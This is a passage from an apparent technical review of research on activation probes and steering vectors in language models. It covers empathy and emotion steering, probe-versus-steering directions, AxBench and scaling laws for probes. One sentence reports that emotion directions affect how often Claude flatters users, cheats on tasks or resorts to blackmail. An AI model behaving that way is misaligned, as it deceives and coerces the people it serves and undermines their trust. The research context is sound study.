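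The result for Qwen is the most reliable. The resonance score rose steadily with steering strength, and twelve random directions of the same length changed it by only 0.016 on average. Adding the recognition direction didn't raise the score, so not every empathy direction produces this gain. GPT-4o's ratings also rose, but the Moonshot judge's did not.

Llama's gain appeared only when Jisun steered at layer 10, where the direction is more closely tied to surface wording, and not at layer 5, the layer chosen using the surface-text control. In Gemma, tripling the steering strength to 24 changed the wording much more but left the score within 0.04 of its starting value.

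The classifier and the directions also share a source, EPITOME grades. If annotators gave high grades to replies full of emotional language, steering could add such language and the classifier would score those replies higher, whether or not readers felt better understood. Only a human panel that passed its own calibration could determine whether they did.

Steering with the recognition direction did not noticeably change the recognition score in any model. Given the classifier's performance on the 16 pairs, Jisun describes the effect as unmeasurable rather than absent.

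Jisun also tried removing a direction from the activations at every layer. Removing Gemma's recognition direction lowered the classifier's recognition score from 0.31 to 0.11, compared with removing random directions, and lowered GPT-4o's rating by 0.40 points. It also shortened the average reply from 100 words to 66. Adjusting for length and prompt reduced the drop in GPT-4o's rating to 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant, but barely changed the drop in the classifier's score. GPT-4o's ratings rose by about 0.007 points with each additional word, so a judge's empathy rating can partly reflect length.

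Cadile reports much higher success from steering, at 65.3% for Qwen, 61.7% for Phi-3, and 94.4% for Dolphin when pushing towards empathy. These rates are hard to compare with Jisun's gains because a success rate doesn't show how far each response moved, and Cadile did not steer with random directions as a control. In a scenario about suicide, Qwen and Phi-3 had a rate of exactly 50% at both layers in the published table. Cadile suggests that models resist steering in such situations, but their responses were also highly empathetic without steering, which left less room for improvement.

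Steering Dolphin away from empathy produced empty outputs, fragments of code and the word "move" repeated many times. Qwen stayed coherent at twice the steering strength. Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, but the two models also differ in architecture, and Phi-3 was nearly as stable as Qwen.

### What readers notice

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues had more success with human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026). They built a direction for each of six emotions from labelled Reddit comments, subtracting the average activation for the other categories from the average for the target emotion. They added these directions at every layer of an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B while it answered 19 prompts. They then collected ratings from 190 participants, ten for each prompt, who had passed a screening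 for the ability to recognise emotions in text.

The participants rated how strongly each text conveyed each emotion, from 0 to 7. The table shows the average rating for the emotion that Diallo and colleagues were steering towards.

| Emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
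| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers can therefore perceive the effect of steering for five of the six emotions. But the directions were not very specific, since texts steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sad to readers. An automatic emotion classifier mostly did not detect this mixing. Its scores for the other emotions tended to stay level or fall.

Readers differed a good deal in their ratings. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of one person's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 means complete agreement. Averaging ten people's ratings raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. Even a score that matched the average reader perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.65 with a single reader's ratings, roughly the square root of the single-reader reliability.

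The abstract reports a mean correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality, but according to the results section, these ratings measure the intensity of the target emotion. For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues averaged the ratings at each of eight steering strengths and correlated the eight human averages with the eight automatic ones. This shows that both kinds of rating rise together as steering gets stronger, but not that the classifier can identify which of two responses to the same request a reader would find more joyful or consider better.

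### When a stronger tone makes text worse

Participants in the same study also rated how comprehensible each text was. For most emotions, comprehensibility stayed fairly stable up to a steering strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise. At 0.35, the highest strength, ratings of disgust and fear were still far above their starting values. Among strongly steered texts, the most emotional one would therefore often be harder to understand than a milder one. Few readers would rate a confusing answer the best, though comprehensibility is only one part of quality.

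In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) found a similar pattern in 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers towards a given sentiment, topic, reading level or degree of toxicity. They assessed quality with automatic measures of repetition, predictability and similarity to reference summaries.

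At strengths above 2, where 1 means adding the mean difference once, quality fell substantially in every model. The models began to invent facts that suited the tone, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. With still stronger steering, they repeated words associated with the target tone. Strong steering reduced quality less in larger models than in smaller ones.

A developer who used a tone direction to choose between summaries could end up favoring inventions like these. A made-up happy event makes a summary more positive, so a probe that accurately measures positive sentiment would probably rank that summary above a factually correct one. Braun and colleagues did not test this, and ordinary sampling produces less extreme text than strong steering does.

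Asking for a tone in the prompt barely reduced quality. With Llama's 1-billion-parameter model, asking for optimism raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting controlled the summaries about as well as steering did. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality.

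### Which traits an expert considers good

A psychologist's judgement of a clinician's traits gives some idea of which tones are desirable. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used persona vectors to study 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, gpt-oss-20b scored responses from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if a model averaged at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was "steerable" if the model averaged below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points. The remaining traits were "intractable", including those for which a model refused to write examples.

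Seventeen of the traits described how a clinician might talk to a patient. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. Both models had the same six natural traits, including empathy, trustworthiness and epistemic humility, and the psychologist had marked all six as desirable. The seventh desirable trait was a tendency to explore the patient's concerns, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation but neither model showed strongly by default.

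If the six natural traits had been picked at random from the seventeen, the chance of all six being desirable would have been about 1 in 1,800, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it reflects the opinion of one expert, who judged the traits and did not rate any responses. The language model that scored the traits was also one of the two models under study.

Several of the undesirable traits, including premature reassurance, excessive validation and over-intimacy, involve too much of something that sounds warm. A direction built by contrasting kind replies with cold ones could easily give replies with these traits its highest scores, because the contrast contains no information about where warmth becomes excessive. A linear score can't peak in the middle of its range, so if the best reply is moderately warm, a projection that rises with warmth will rank an effusive reply above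 it.

A tone direction is also of little use for the natural traits, because the models already show them. If nearly every reply that a model writes as a clinician is empathetic, empathy won't distinguish the best replies from the others. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models don't show by default, such as exaggeration, sycophancy and making things up.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B along two persona vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both weakened markedly in 40. None of those 40 pairs included a natural trait. So a developer who wants replies to be both humorous and assertive, for example, can't assume that adding the two directions will produce both.

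### A model's preferences between activities

Anthropic's work on emotion directions measures preferences directly, but only the model's own. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral texts varied most.

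They then showed Claude pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They used the choices to calculate a chess-style Elo score for each activity. In separate prompts, they measured how strongly each activity's description activated each emotion direction. Activation correlated with Elo at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The directions came from stories without preference labels, so a direction for emotional tone can predict at least one kind of preference without being fitted to it.

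Steering changed the choices too. Adding the "blissful" direction to the descriptions of half the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion had predicted preferences.

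A preference for pleasant activities over harmful ones is very different from a reader's preference between two answers. The activities vary widely in how good or bad they are, while two competent answers may have a similar emotional tone. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the directions influence how often Claude flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail. These effects are relevant to quality, but they don't show that a projection can identify the better of two ordinary responses.

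Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated part of this work in Apertus-8B, a fully open model, and Gemma-4-E4B. They found the axis along which the 171 emotion directions differed most and compared it with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion word is. The highest correlation was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation emerged in the second half of Apertus's layers but peaked early in Gemma and then faded, so the same relative depth may not work in both. They did not test steering or preferences, so it's unknown whether the link to Claude's choices holds in these models.

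### Would a warmth direction choose the best response?

None of these studies tests whether a tone direction fitted without quality labels identifies the responses that people judge best. There may be no published test of this across several model families. The available results on tone and on preference, even combined, are only indirect evidence.

Suppose a direction picks the warmer of two responses 80% of the time, and readers judge the warmer response to be better 60% of the time. If the direction's mistakes are unrelated to quality, it will pick the better response in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of pairs. Its accuracy would fall to 40% if all its mistakes were in pairs where the warmer response is better, and rise to 80% if they were all in pairs where the warmer response is worse.

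Results on strongly contrasting texts are also likely to overstate how well a direction would choose between a model's ordinary responses, which tend to be more alike. If the correlation between projection and judged quality is *r* over a varied set, and the spread of the projections shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation becomes

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

assuming the same straight-line relationship and the same amount of noise. With *r* = 0.71 and *u* = 0.3, it falls to 0.29. Even if Cadile's correlation of 0.71 had been with quality instead of empathy, it might therefore be little help in choosing between 16 similar drafts.

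For a direct test, researchers would build directions for warmth from contrasting texts in perhaps eight reader models, two sizes from each of four families. They would fix the layer and the sign before seeing any quality ratings. One writer model would then produce several responses to each request by ordinary sampling, with no instruction about tone. Every reader model would score the same responses, so differences in the results would come from the readers and their directions.

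The requests would need to include some where warmth probably helps, such as a message from someone grieving, and some where it may not, such as a request for a legal definition. People would compare two responses to the same request and say which was better overall and, separately, which was warmer. Several people would judge each pair, after passing a calibration test like the one Jisun's volunteers failed. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from 50% with reasonable confidence would take nearly 800 independent pairs, but the same pairs could be used for every reader model.

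The warmth judgements would show why a direction fails to predict ratings. If it can't identify the warmer response, it measures warmth poorly. If it can, but raters prefer the warmer response only half the time, even a perfect measure of warmth would be useless for selection. Comparisons with random directions, response length and a probe trained on preferences would show whether the tone direction adds anything. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of request would matter most, because an overall figure could hide failure on legal questions if the direction succeeds on messages from grieving people.

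## Is the direction that predicts best also the one that steers best?

Sadeghi and Becker searched for the direction that predicts best and the one that steers best, and found different directions in nearly every test. Researchers often use one direction for both, as Jisun and Cadile each did when reading empathy from text and steering replies towards it.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

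In the earlier example with two-entry activations, the class averages differed by *d* = (2, 1). The best probe was the Fisher discriminant, (0.5, 4), which gives very little weight to the noisy first entry.

Suppose the average activation is (0, 0) for negative examples and (2, 1) for positive ones. Adding 0.31 times the discriminant to the negative average gives (0.15, 1.23). This activation has a probe score of 5, the same as the positive average. But its first entry has moved only 8% of the way to the positive average, and its second has overshot by 23%. If later layers respond mainly to the first entry, the output will barely change.

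A noisy entry of the activation vector predicts poorly in a probe, but later layers may still depend on it. For example, an entry that responds to both sentiment and topic will vary a lot among positive reviews because their topics differ, and the model may still use it to choose its next word.

Sadeghi and Becker use a known result to make the distinction precise. If a share *p* of the examples is positive and *S* is the covariance within each class, the covariance of all the activations together is

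Σ = *S* + *p*(1 − *p*)*dd*ᵀ.

Multiplying this by the Fisher discriminant *w* = *S*⁻¹*d* gives

Σ*w* = [1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*] *d*.

The left side measures how each entry of the activation varies with the probe's score, and the right side is a multiple of the mean difference *d*. So across real texts, a higher score goes with a shift along *d*, not along the probe. Steering along *d* imitates that shift. This doesn't prove that *d* steers best, because the algebra doesn't describe how the rest of the network responds.

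### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that predicts best also steers best, using their family of directions, in which a larger *k* turns the direction from the Fisher discriminant towards the mean difference. They tried 13 values of *k*, plus the mean difference, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

A direction can seem to steer better only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, they measured how much each direction changed the model's next-token probabilities after 200 neutral sentences. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one sentence is

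Σ *p*₀(*v*) log(*p*₀(*v*) / *p*₁(*v*)),

where *p*₀(*v*) and *p*₁(*v*) are the probabilities of token *v* without and with steering. It is zero if steering changes nothing. They tried each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at the same small divergence, between 0.001 and 0.003 depending on the model and concept.

For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, the model was given the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

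The table shows each direction's effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The values of *k* are multiples of the average variance.

| Concept and model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21 | 74 | 100 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25 | 80 | 112 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64 | 107 | 103 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76 | 121 | 129 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79 | 142 | 151 |
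| Sentiment, Gemma | 100 | 127 | 116 |

Probes predicted best with *k* between 1 and 3, but steering worked best with *k* between 10 and 316. For truthfulness, the best probe therefore had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction steered clearly better than the mean difference.

Even the mean difference had only a modest effect at this strength. It raised the truthfulness measure by 0.33 in Llama, 0.56 in Gemma and 0.60 in Qwen. On average, these increases multiply the probability of the true answer relative to the leading false one by about 1.4 to 1.8, which often won't change the model's choice.

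A simple model, in which only the part of the push along the mean difference has any effect, explains most of the pattern. At *k* = 1, the cosine similarity between the direction and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The model therefore predicts a weak effect, 38% in Llama and 33% in the other two language models for truthfulness. Across all 14 directions, its predictions correlated at 0.91 or higher with the measured effects. The predictions were far too low for Gemma, so some of the effect there came from other parts of the push.

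Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where adding the mean difference didn't make true answers more likely.

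### Why sentiment looked different

For sentiment, steering with the best probe had 99% to 111% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. Directions between the two steered even better. When Sadeghi and Becker chose one using half of the held-out reviews, it beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% on the other half.

This was partly because the probe and the steering used different texts. The probe read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker refitted the directions on the steering prompts, the direction with *k* = 1 had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the mean difference. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

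Matching the texts for truthfulness required removing an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma, this cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction with *k* = 1, one of the best probes, then steered 30% better than the mean difference. In all six cases, including this one, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. But a developer who always steers with the mean difference will sometimes use a poor direction.

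### Probes, steering and prompting in AxBench

An earlier and broader comparison found a similar result. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most methods learned each concept from 144 example texts. A judge model rated steered responses from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, whether they followed the user's instruction, and how fluent they were.

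The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*),

which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent response full of bridges that ignores the question scores 0, and ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. The table averages the results over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
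| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference's steering score was more than twice the probe's. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each method and concept instead of holding the side effect constant, so the two studies agree even though they set steering strength differently.

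They also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one whose description matched it, raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

The AUROCs in the table are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, while Gemma wrote most of those that didn't, so differences between the two models' writing may have made the concepts easier to detect.

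One direction can detect a concept and steer outputs fairly well if it is trained to do both. Wu and colleagues trained a direction to detect a concept and to make example texts more probable when it is added to the activations. It detected concepts about as well as the best methods and steered far better than the mean-difference direction.

Prompting still scored highest, and its lead was greatest in the larger model. These results are for models from 2024. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steering roughly matched prompting in the larger models, but that study measured different things, so it doesn't show that steering has caught up.

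### Accurate layers can be bad places to steer

A developer who wants to steer also has to choose a layer, and Sadeghi and Becker's results for Llama show that the accuracy of the best probe is a poor guide to that choice. Layer numbers start from 0, and the steering columns give the effect of steering with the mean difference, in the units described above.

| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC of best direction | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, AUROC of best direction | Sentiment, steering |
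|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.31 | 0.957 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.12 | 0.974 | 1.07 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

Between layers 14 and 28, the AUROC for truthfulness fell by only 0.023, but the steering effect almost vanished. Steering for sentiment became more effective over the same layers, possibly because the sentiment test requires only a shift between positive and negative words at the next token, which a change in a late layer can produce directly. Preferring a true answer may need more processing after the change. The comparison is rough because the permitted side effect also varied between layers.

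### When steering is reliable

Even a direction that steers well on average can push individual answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude of an AI assistant. For each set, they computed a mean difference from 250 questions and added it to Llama-2-7b-chat's activations on 500 others. The answer that matched the target behaviour became less likely in about a third of all cases, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

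Two measurements on the training examples predicted which sets of examples would steer well. One is how closely the examples agree on a direction. Each training question gives an activation for the matching answer and one for the opposite answer, and the difference between them is a direction. The higher the cosine similarity between these directions and their average, the better a single vector represents them all.

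The other measurement is separation along the mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of the same project, measures this with the discriminability index,

*d*′ = |*m*₁ − *m*₀| / √(½(*v*₁ + *v*₀)),

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average projections of the positive and negative examples, and *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the variances of those projections. In the two-entry example, the averages are 5 apart along the mean difference and the variance is 16.25, so *d*′ is 5 / √16.25 = 1.24. For normal distributions with equal variances, the AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2), which gives 0.81, as before.

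Higher agreement and higher *d*′ both went with larger steering effects and fewer answers pushed the wrong way. This is compatible with the finding that the best probe is not the best steering vector, because *d*′ was compared here across behaviours, always along the mean difference, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for one behaviour. A behaviour can be easier to steer when its mean difference separates the classes well, even if turning that direction towards a more accurate probe would weaken the steering.

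Part of the link with effect size may come from stronger pushes. If many differences have equal length and an average cosine similarity of *c* with each other, their mean has √*c* times that length. Braun and colleagues added each mean at its full length, so raising *c* from 0.25 to 0.64 makes the push 60% stronger. The thesis also reports that individual differences were longer in the sets that steered well. The share of answers pushed the wrong way is better evidence, since making a small push stronger usually doesn't reverse its effect.

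Braun and colleagues also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. For the same behaviour, the vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet on average they steered about equally well. One behaviour may therefore have many usable steering directions. All of these results come from one 2023 model and multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for longer responses.

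Separation along the mean difference seems to help with choosing a layer. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that *d*′ identified the best steering layer for five sets of multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-9B. This is compatible with the table above, because the table gives the AUROC of the best probe at each layer, not of the mean difference.

In sets with a high *d*′, Hundia and colleagues also predicted whether steering had worked on a single example from the position of a generated token's activation along the mean difference. This would be harder in sets with a low *d*′, because activations of both kinds largely overlap along that direction.

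The general rule does not hold for every model. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, Gemma's mean-difference direction was a poor probe but steered truthfulness nearly as strongly as Qwen's.

### Predicting the quality of steered text

A developer also needs to know whether steered text is good. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tried to predict this from signals inside the model. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards nine concepts, including anger, London and weddings, while the models continued "I think" for 30 tokens. They varied the steering strength and method, which gave 1,152 combinations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how coherent it was. The quality score was the concept rating multiplied by the coherence rating.

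One of the signals was the branching factor, which is roughly how many next tokens the model is choosing between. It is 8 when the model gives eight tokens equal probability. The other signals measured how far steering moved the activations towards the vocabulary associated with the steering vector. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, combined these signals with the steering strength.

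On held-out combinations, it explained 47% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 54% of the variation in Gemini's, equivalent to correlations of about 0.69 and 0.74 between predicted and actual scores. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.84 with each other in a smaller comparison, so the predictions were moderately good.

It's unclear how much of this came from the internal signals. Steering strength alone should predict quality to some extent, since very weak steering leaves the concept out and very strong steering makes text incoherent, but Jafari and colleagues didn't report such a prediction. They also computed the signals at the end of the 30 tokens, so the prediction wasn't available until the text was complete.

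The task was also much easier than choosing between good answers to one request. The combinations ranged from no steering to extremely strong steering, and quality meant expressing a concept coherently, not giving an answer that a reader would prefer. A score like this might help a developer discard failed steering attempts, but it may not identify the best successful ones.

Jafari and colleagues found that the way a vector is applied also matters. They compared adding the vector with rotating the activation towards the mean difference, which keeps the activation's length the same. Rotation raised the average score given by GPT-4o-mini from 0.22 to 0.28 for the smaller model and from 0.25 to 0.29 for the larger one. Sadeghi and Becker also tried a form of rotation, and in the four cases where it produced a comparable side effect, the best steering direction was again closer to the mean difference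 than the best probe was.

### Removing a direction

Adding a direction shows whether it can change the output. Removing it tests whether the model was using it. For a direction *u* of length 1, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*.

If *h* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection of *h* onto *u* is 0.4. Subtracting 0.4*u* from *h* gives *h*′ = (1.76, −1.32, 0.5), whose projection onto *u* is 0. Doing this at every layer and token during generation prevents the model from using that direction.

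After removing a direction, a researcher can check whether a new probe can still find the property and whether the model's output has changed. The result of the first check depends heavily on which direction she removes. In the two-entry example, removing the Fisher discriminant leaves the class averages 1.86 apart, and a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.75. Removing the mean difference makes the averages identical, so no linear probe could do better than chance. This may explain why, in the 2023 experiment on pleasant sentences, removing the logistic regression direction made no visible difference to a new classifier. With real activations, even removing the mean difference may leave some information behind, because the estimate of that difference is never exact.

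The second check tests whether removing the direction changes the model's output. If the output stays the same, the model may not depend on the direction, or it may have the same information along other directions. If the output changes, the removal may have damaged the model more generally. Removing random directions for comparison and checking the effect on unrelated text can help detect such damage.

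Setting a projection to zero can itself be a large disturbance. If a projection is normally around 50, zero is an extreme value, and setting the projection to its average of 50 is a fairer test. Even then, ratings can change for a simple reason, such as the shorter replies in Jisun's removal experiment.

To test whether a model uses a quality direction to write well, researchers could remove the direction while the model writes and ask judges to compare the results with ordinary responses. A drop in quality would suggest that it does. If quality didn't drop, the direction would still be just as good at predicting which responses judges prefer.

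### Which uses need causal evidence

Ranking finished responses requires only prediction, so Kirin's preference probe and SWIFT, which scores math solutions, can be useful for best-of-*n* selection even if their directions are useless for steering. The same is true of Di Cicco's probe if a developer uses it to send difficult programming tasks to a stronger model.

Steering experiments are also a poor way to detect a probe that relies on length instead of quality, because a direction for length might steer length very effectively. Testing the probe on new kinds of responses, including long bad ones and short good ones, is a more direct check.

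A developer who wants to change what the model writes needs causal evidence, as does a researcher who claims that the model itself uses the direction. The developer must show that judges prefer the steered responses to unsteered ones, and to responses steered along random directions with a similar side effect. A change in the projection or in the probability of a few words isn't enough to show that steering improves the responses.

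Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and then steered the models along a mean difference towards "unknown". On questions where a model gave varying wrong answers when asked repeatedly, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points. When a model kept repeating the same wrong answer, steering raised the share by only 2 to 5 points.

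Steering also made the models stop answering some questions they had answered correctly. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to decide which questions to steer. In Qwen, this cut the loss of correct answers from 3.0 to 0.8 percentage points and kept 84% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Llama, it cut the loss from 7.5 to 2.5 points but kept only 65% of the gain. The loss in Gemma was under one point even without the probe.

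This system uses the probe only to predict which questions the model will get wrong, and uses the mean difference to change the answers. A simpler predictor did about as well as the probe. Steering only when the model's probabilities for its first answer token were widely spread kept 90% of the gain in Llama, 76% in Qwen and 98% in Gemma, though it lost somewhat more correct answers in Llama and Qwen.

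## Does the same method work equally well in other families and sizes?

Researchers who fit a new direction for each model often get unequal results. For example, Jisun's method for steering towards empathy raised the measured score about six times as much in Qwen as in Gemma. Such a gap could come from differences in the models' size, design or training, or from how the researcher measured the effect.

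### Larger models usually give more accurate probes

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports probes for grammatical sentences in 25 models. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of 67 test sets in Pythia-14m, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. The number of parameters was the best predictor of success.

Probes can improve only slightly as models get larger. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe for conversations with serious consequences had an average AUROC of 0.887 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 in Llama-3.3-70B. Scores from asking the model directly rose more, from 0.877 in the 8B Llama to 0.929 in the 70B one, so the probe was slightly better than prompting in the small model and slightly worse in the large one. Preference probes also improved slowly in Li and colleagues'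 study, gaining 5.5 points when model size increased sixteenfold.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of size in 20 models from five families. One of their six tasks was to tell true statements from copies with one fact changed. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and found that, with enough training labels, it follows

*E*(*N*) = *AN*^(−*α*),

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to each family. For Qwen2.5, *A* was 0.15 and *α* was 0.22, and the measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion.

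The same law fitted every family, but with different slopes. Doubling the size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5, 21% in Gemma-4, 14% in Qwen2.5, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3. An eightfold increase would therefore remove more than half of the error in Qwen3.5 and about a fifth of it in Ministral-3. These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token. A linear probe on the last token followed the same law with different constants.

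Small models also need far more labels. To get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, the probe needed about 8,200 labels in the 0.5B model and 240 in the 72B one. For *D* labels, Wu and Wei's formula is

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*),

with *B* = 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With 1,000 labels, this gives an AUROC of about 0.56 for the 0.5B model and 0.82 for the 72B one. With a million labels it gives 0.82 and 0.94, so the gap between the models shrinks by more than half although neither model has changed.

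The remaining gap may partly reflect differences in what the models know. One statement in the truth task is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and a model that never learned this can't encode whether it is true. Larger models know more facts, so their probes could do better even if these models don't encode the facts they know any more clearly than smaller models do.

### Errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal

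Size made much less difference in a study of a property closer to correctness. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) looked for signs that a model is about to predict the next token badly. The simplest sign is low confidence, which the model's output probabilities already show. A probe that only detects low confidence adds nothing, so Carmichael removed confidence from what the probe had to predict.

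He ran the models on Wikipedia text and recorded the loss at each token, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. He fitted a linear regression that predicts the loss from the model's highest next-token probability and the length of the activation vector. The probe's task was to predict whether the loss was above or below the regression's prediction.

Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.9 in two places, and the regression predicts a loss of 0.4 for both. In the first place, that token is correct, so the loss is 0.1 and the label is "below". In the second, the correct token had a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.9 and the label is "above". Confidence is the same in both places, so a probe has to use something else to tell them apart.

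Carmichael scored probes by the rank correlation between their projections and the loss, controlling for confidence and activation length. These controls lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 in the smallest GPT-2 model. Across 14 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and GPT-2 families, they removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. An uncorrected correlation can therefore make a model's activations look much more informative than its output when most of the information is in both.

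### Why Carmichael puts configuration before scale

His best evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models that share training data and most of their training procedure but differ in size, number of layers, and number of attention heads.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Correlation after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
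| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The two low-scoring models are the ones with 24 layers and 16 heads. A third model of that shape, trained on the same data with duplicates removed, scored 0.100. Size alone doesn't explain the low scores, because the 1B model is between the two low-scoring models in size and scored more than twice as high. Small nonlinear probes didn't bring the low-scoring models up to the level of the others.

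Model size also mattered little within some other families. Correlations stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and between 0.29 and 0.30 in four sizes of GPT-2. But in Llama, the correlation fell from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion and 0.093 at 8 billion.

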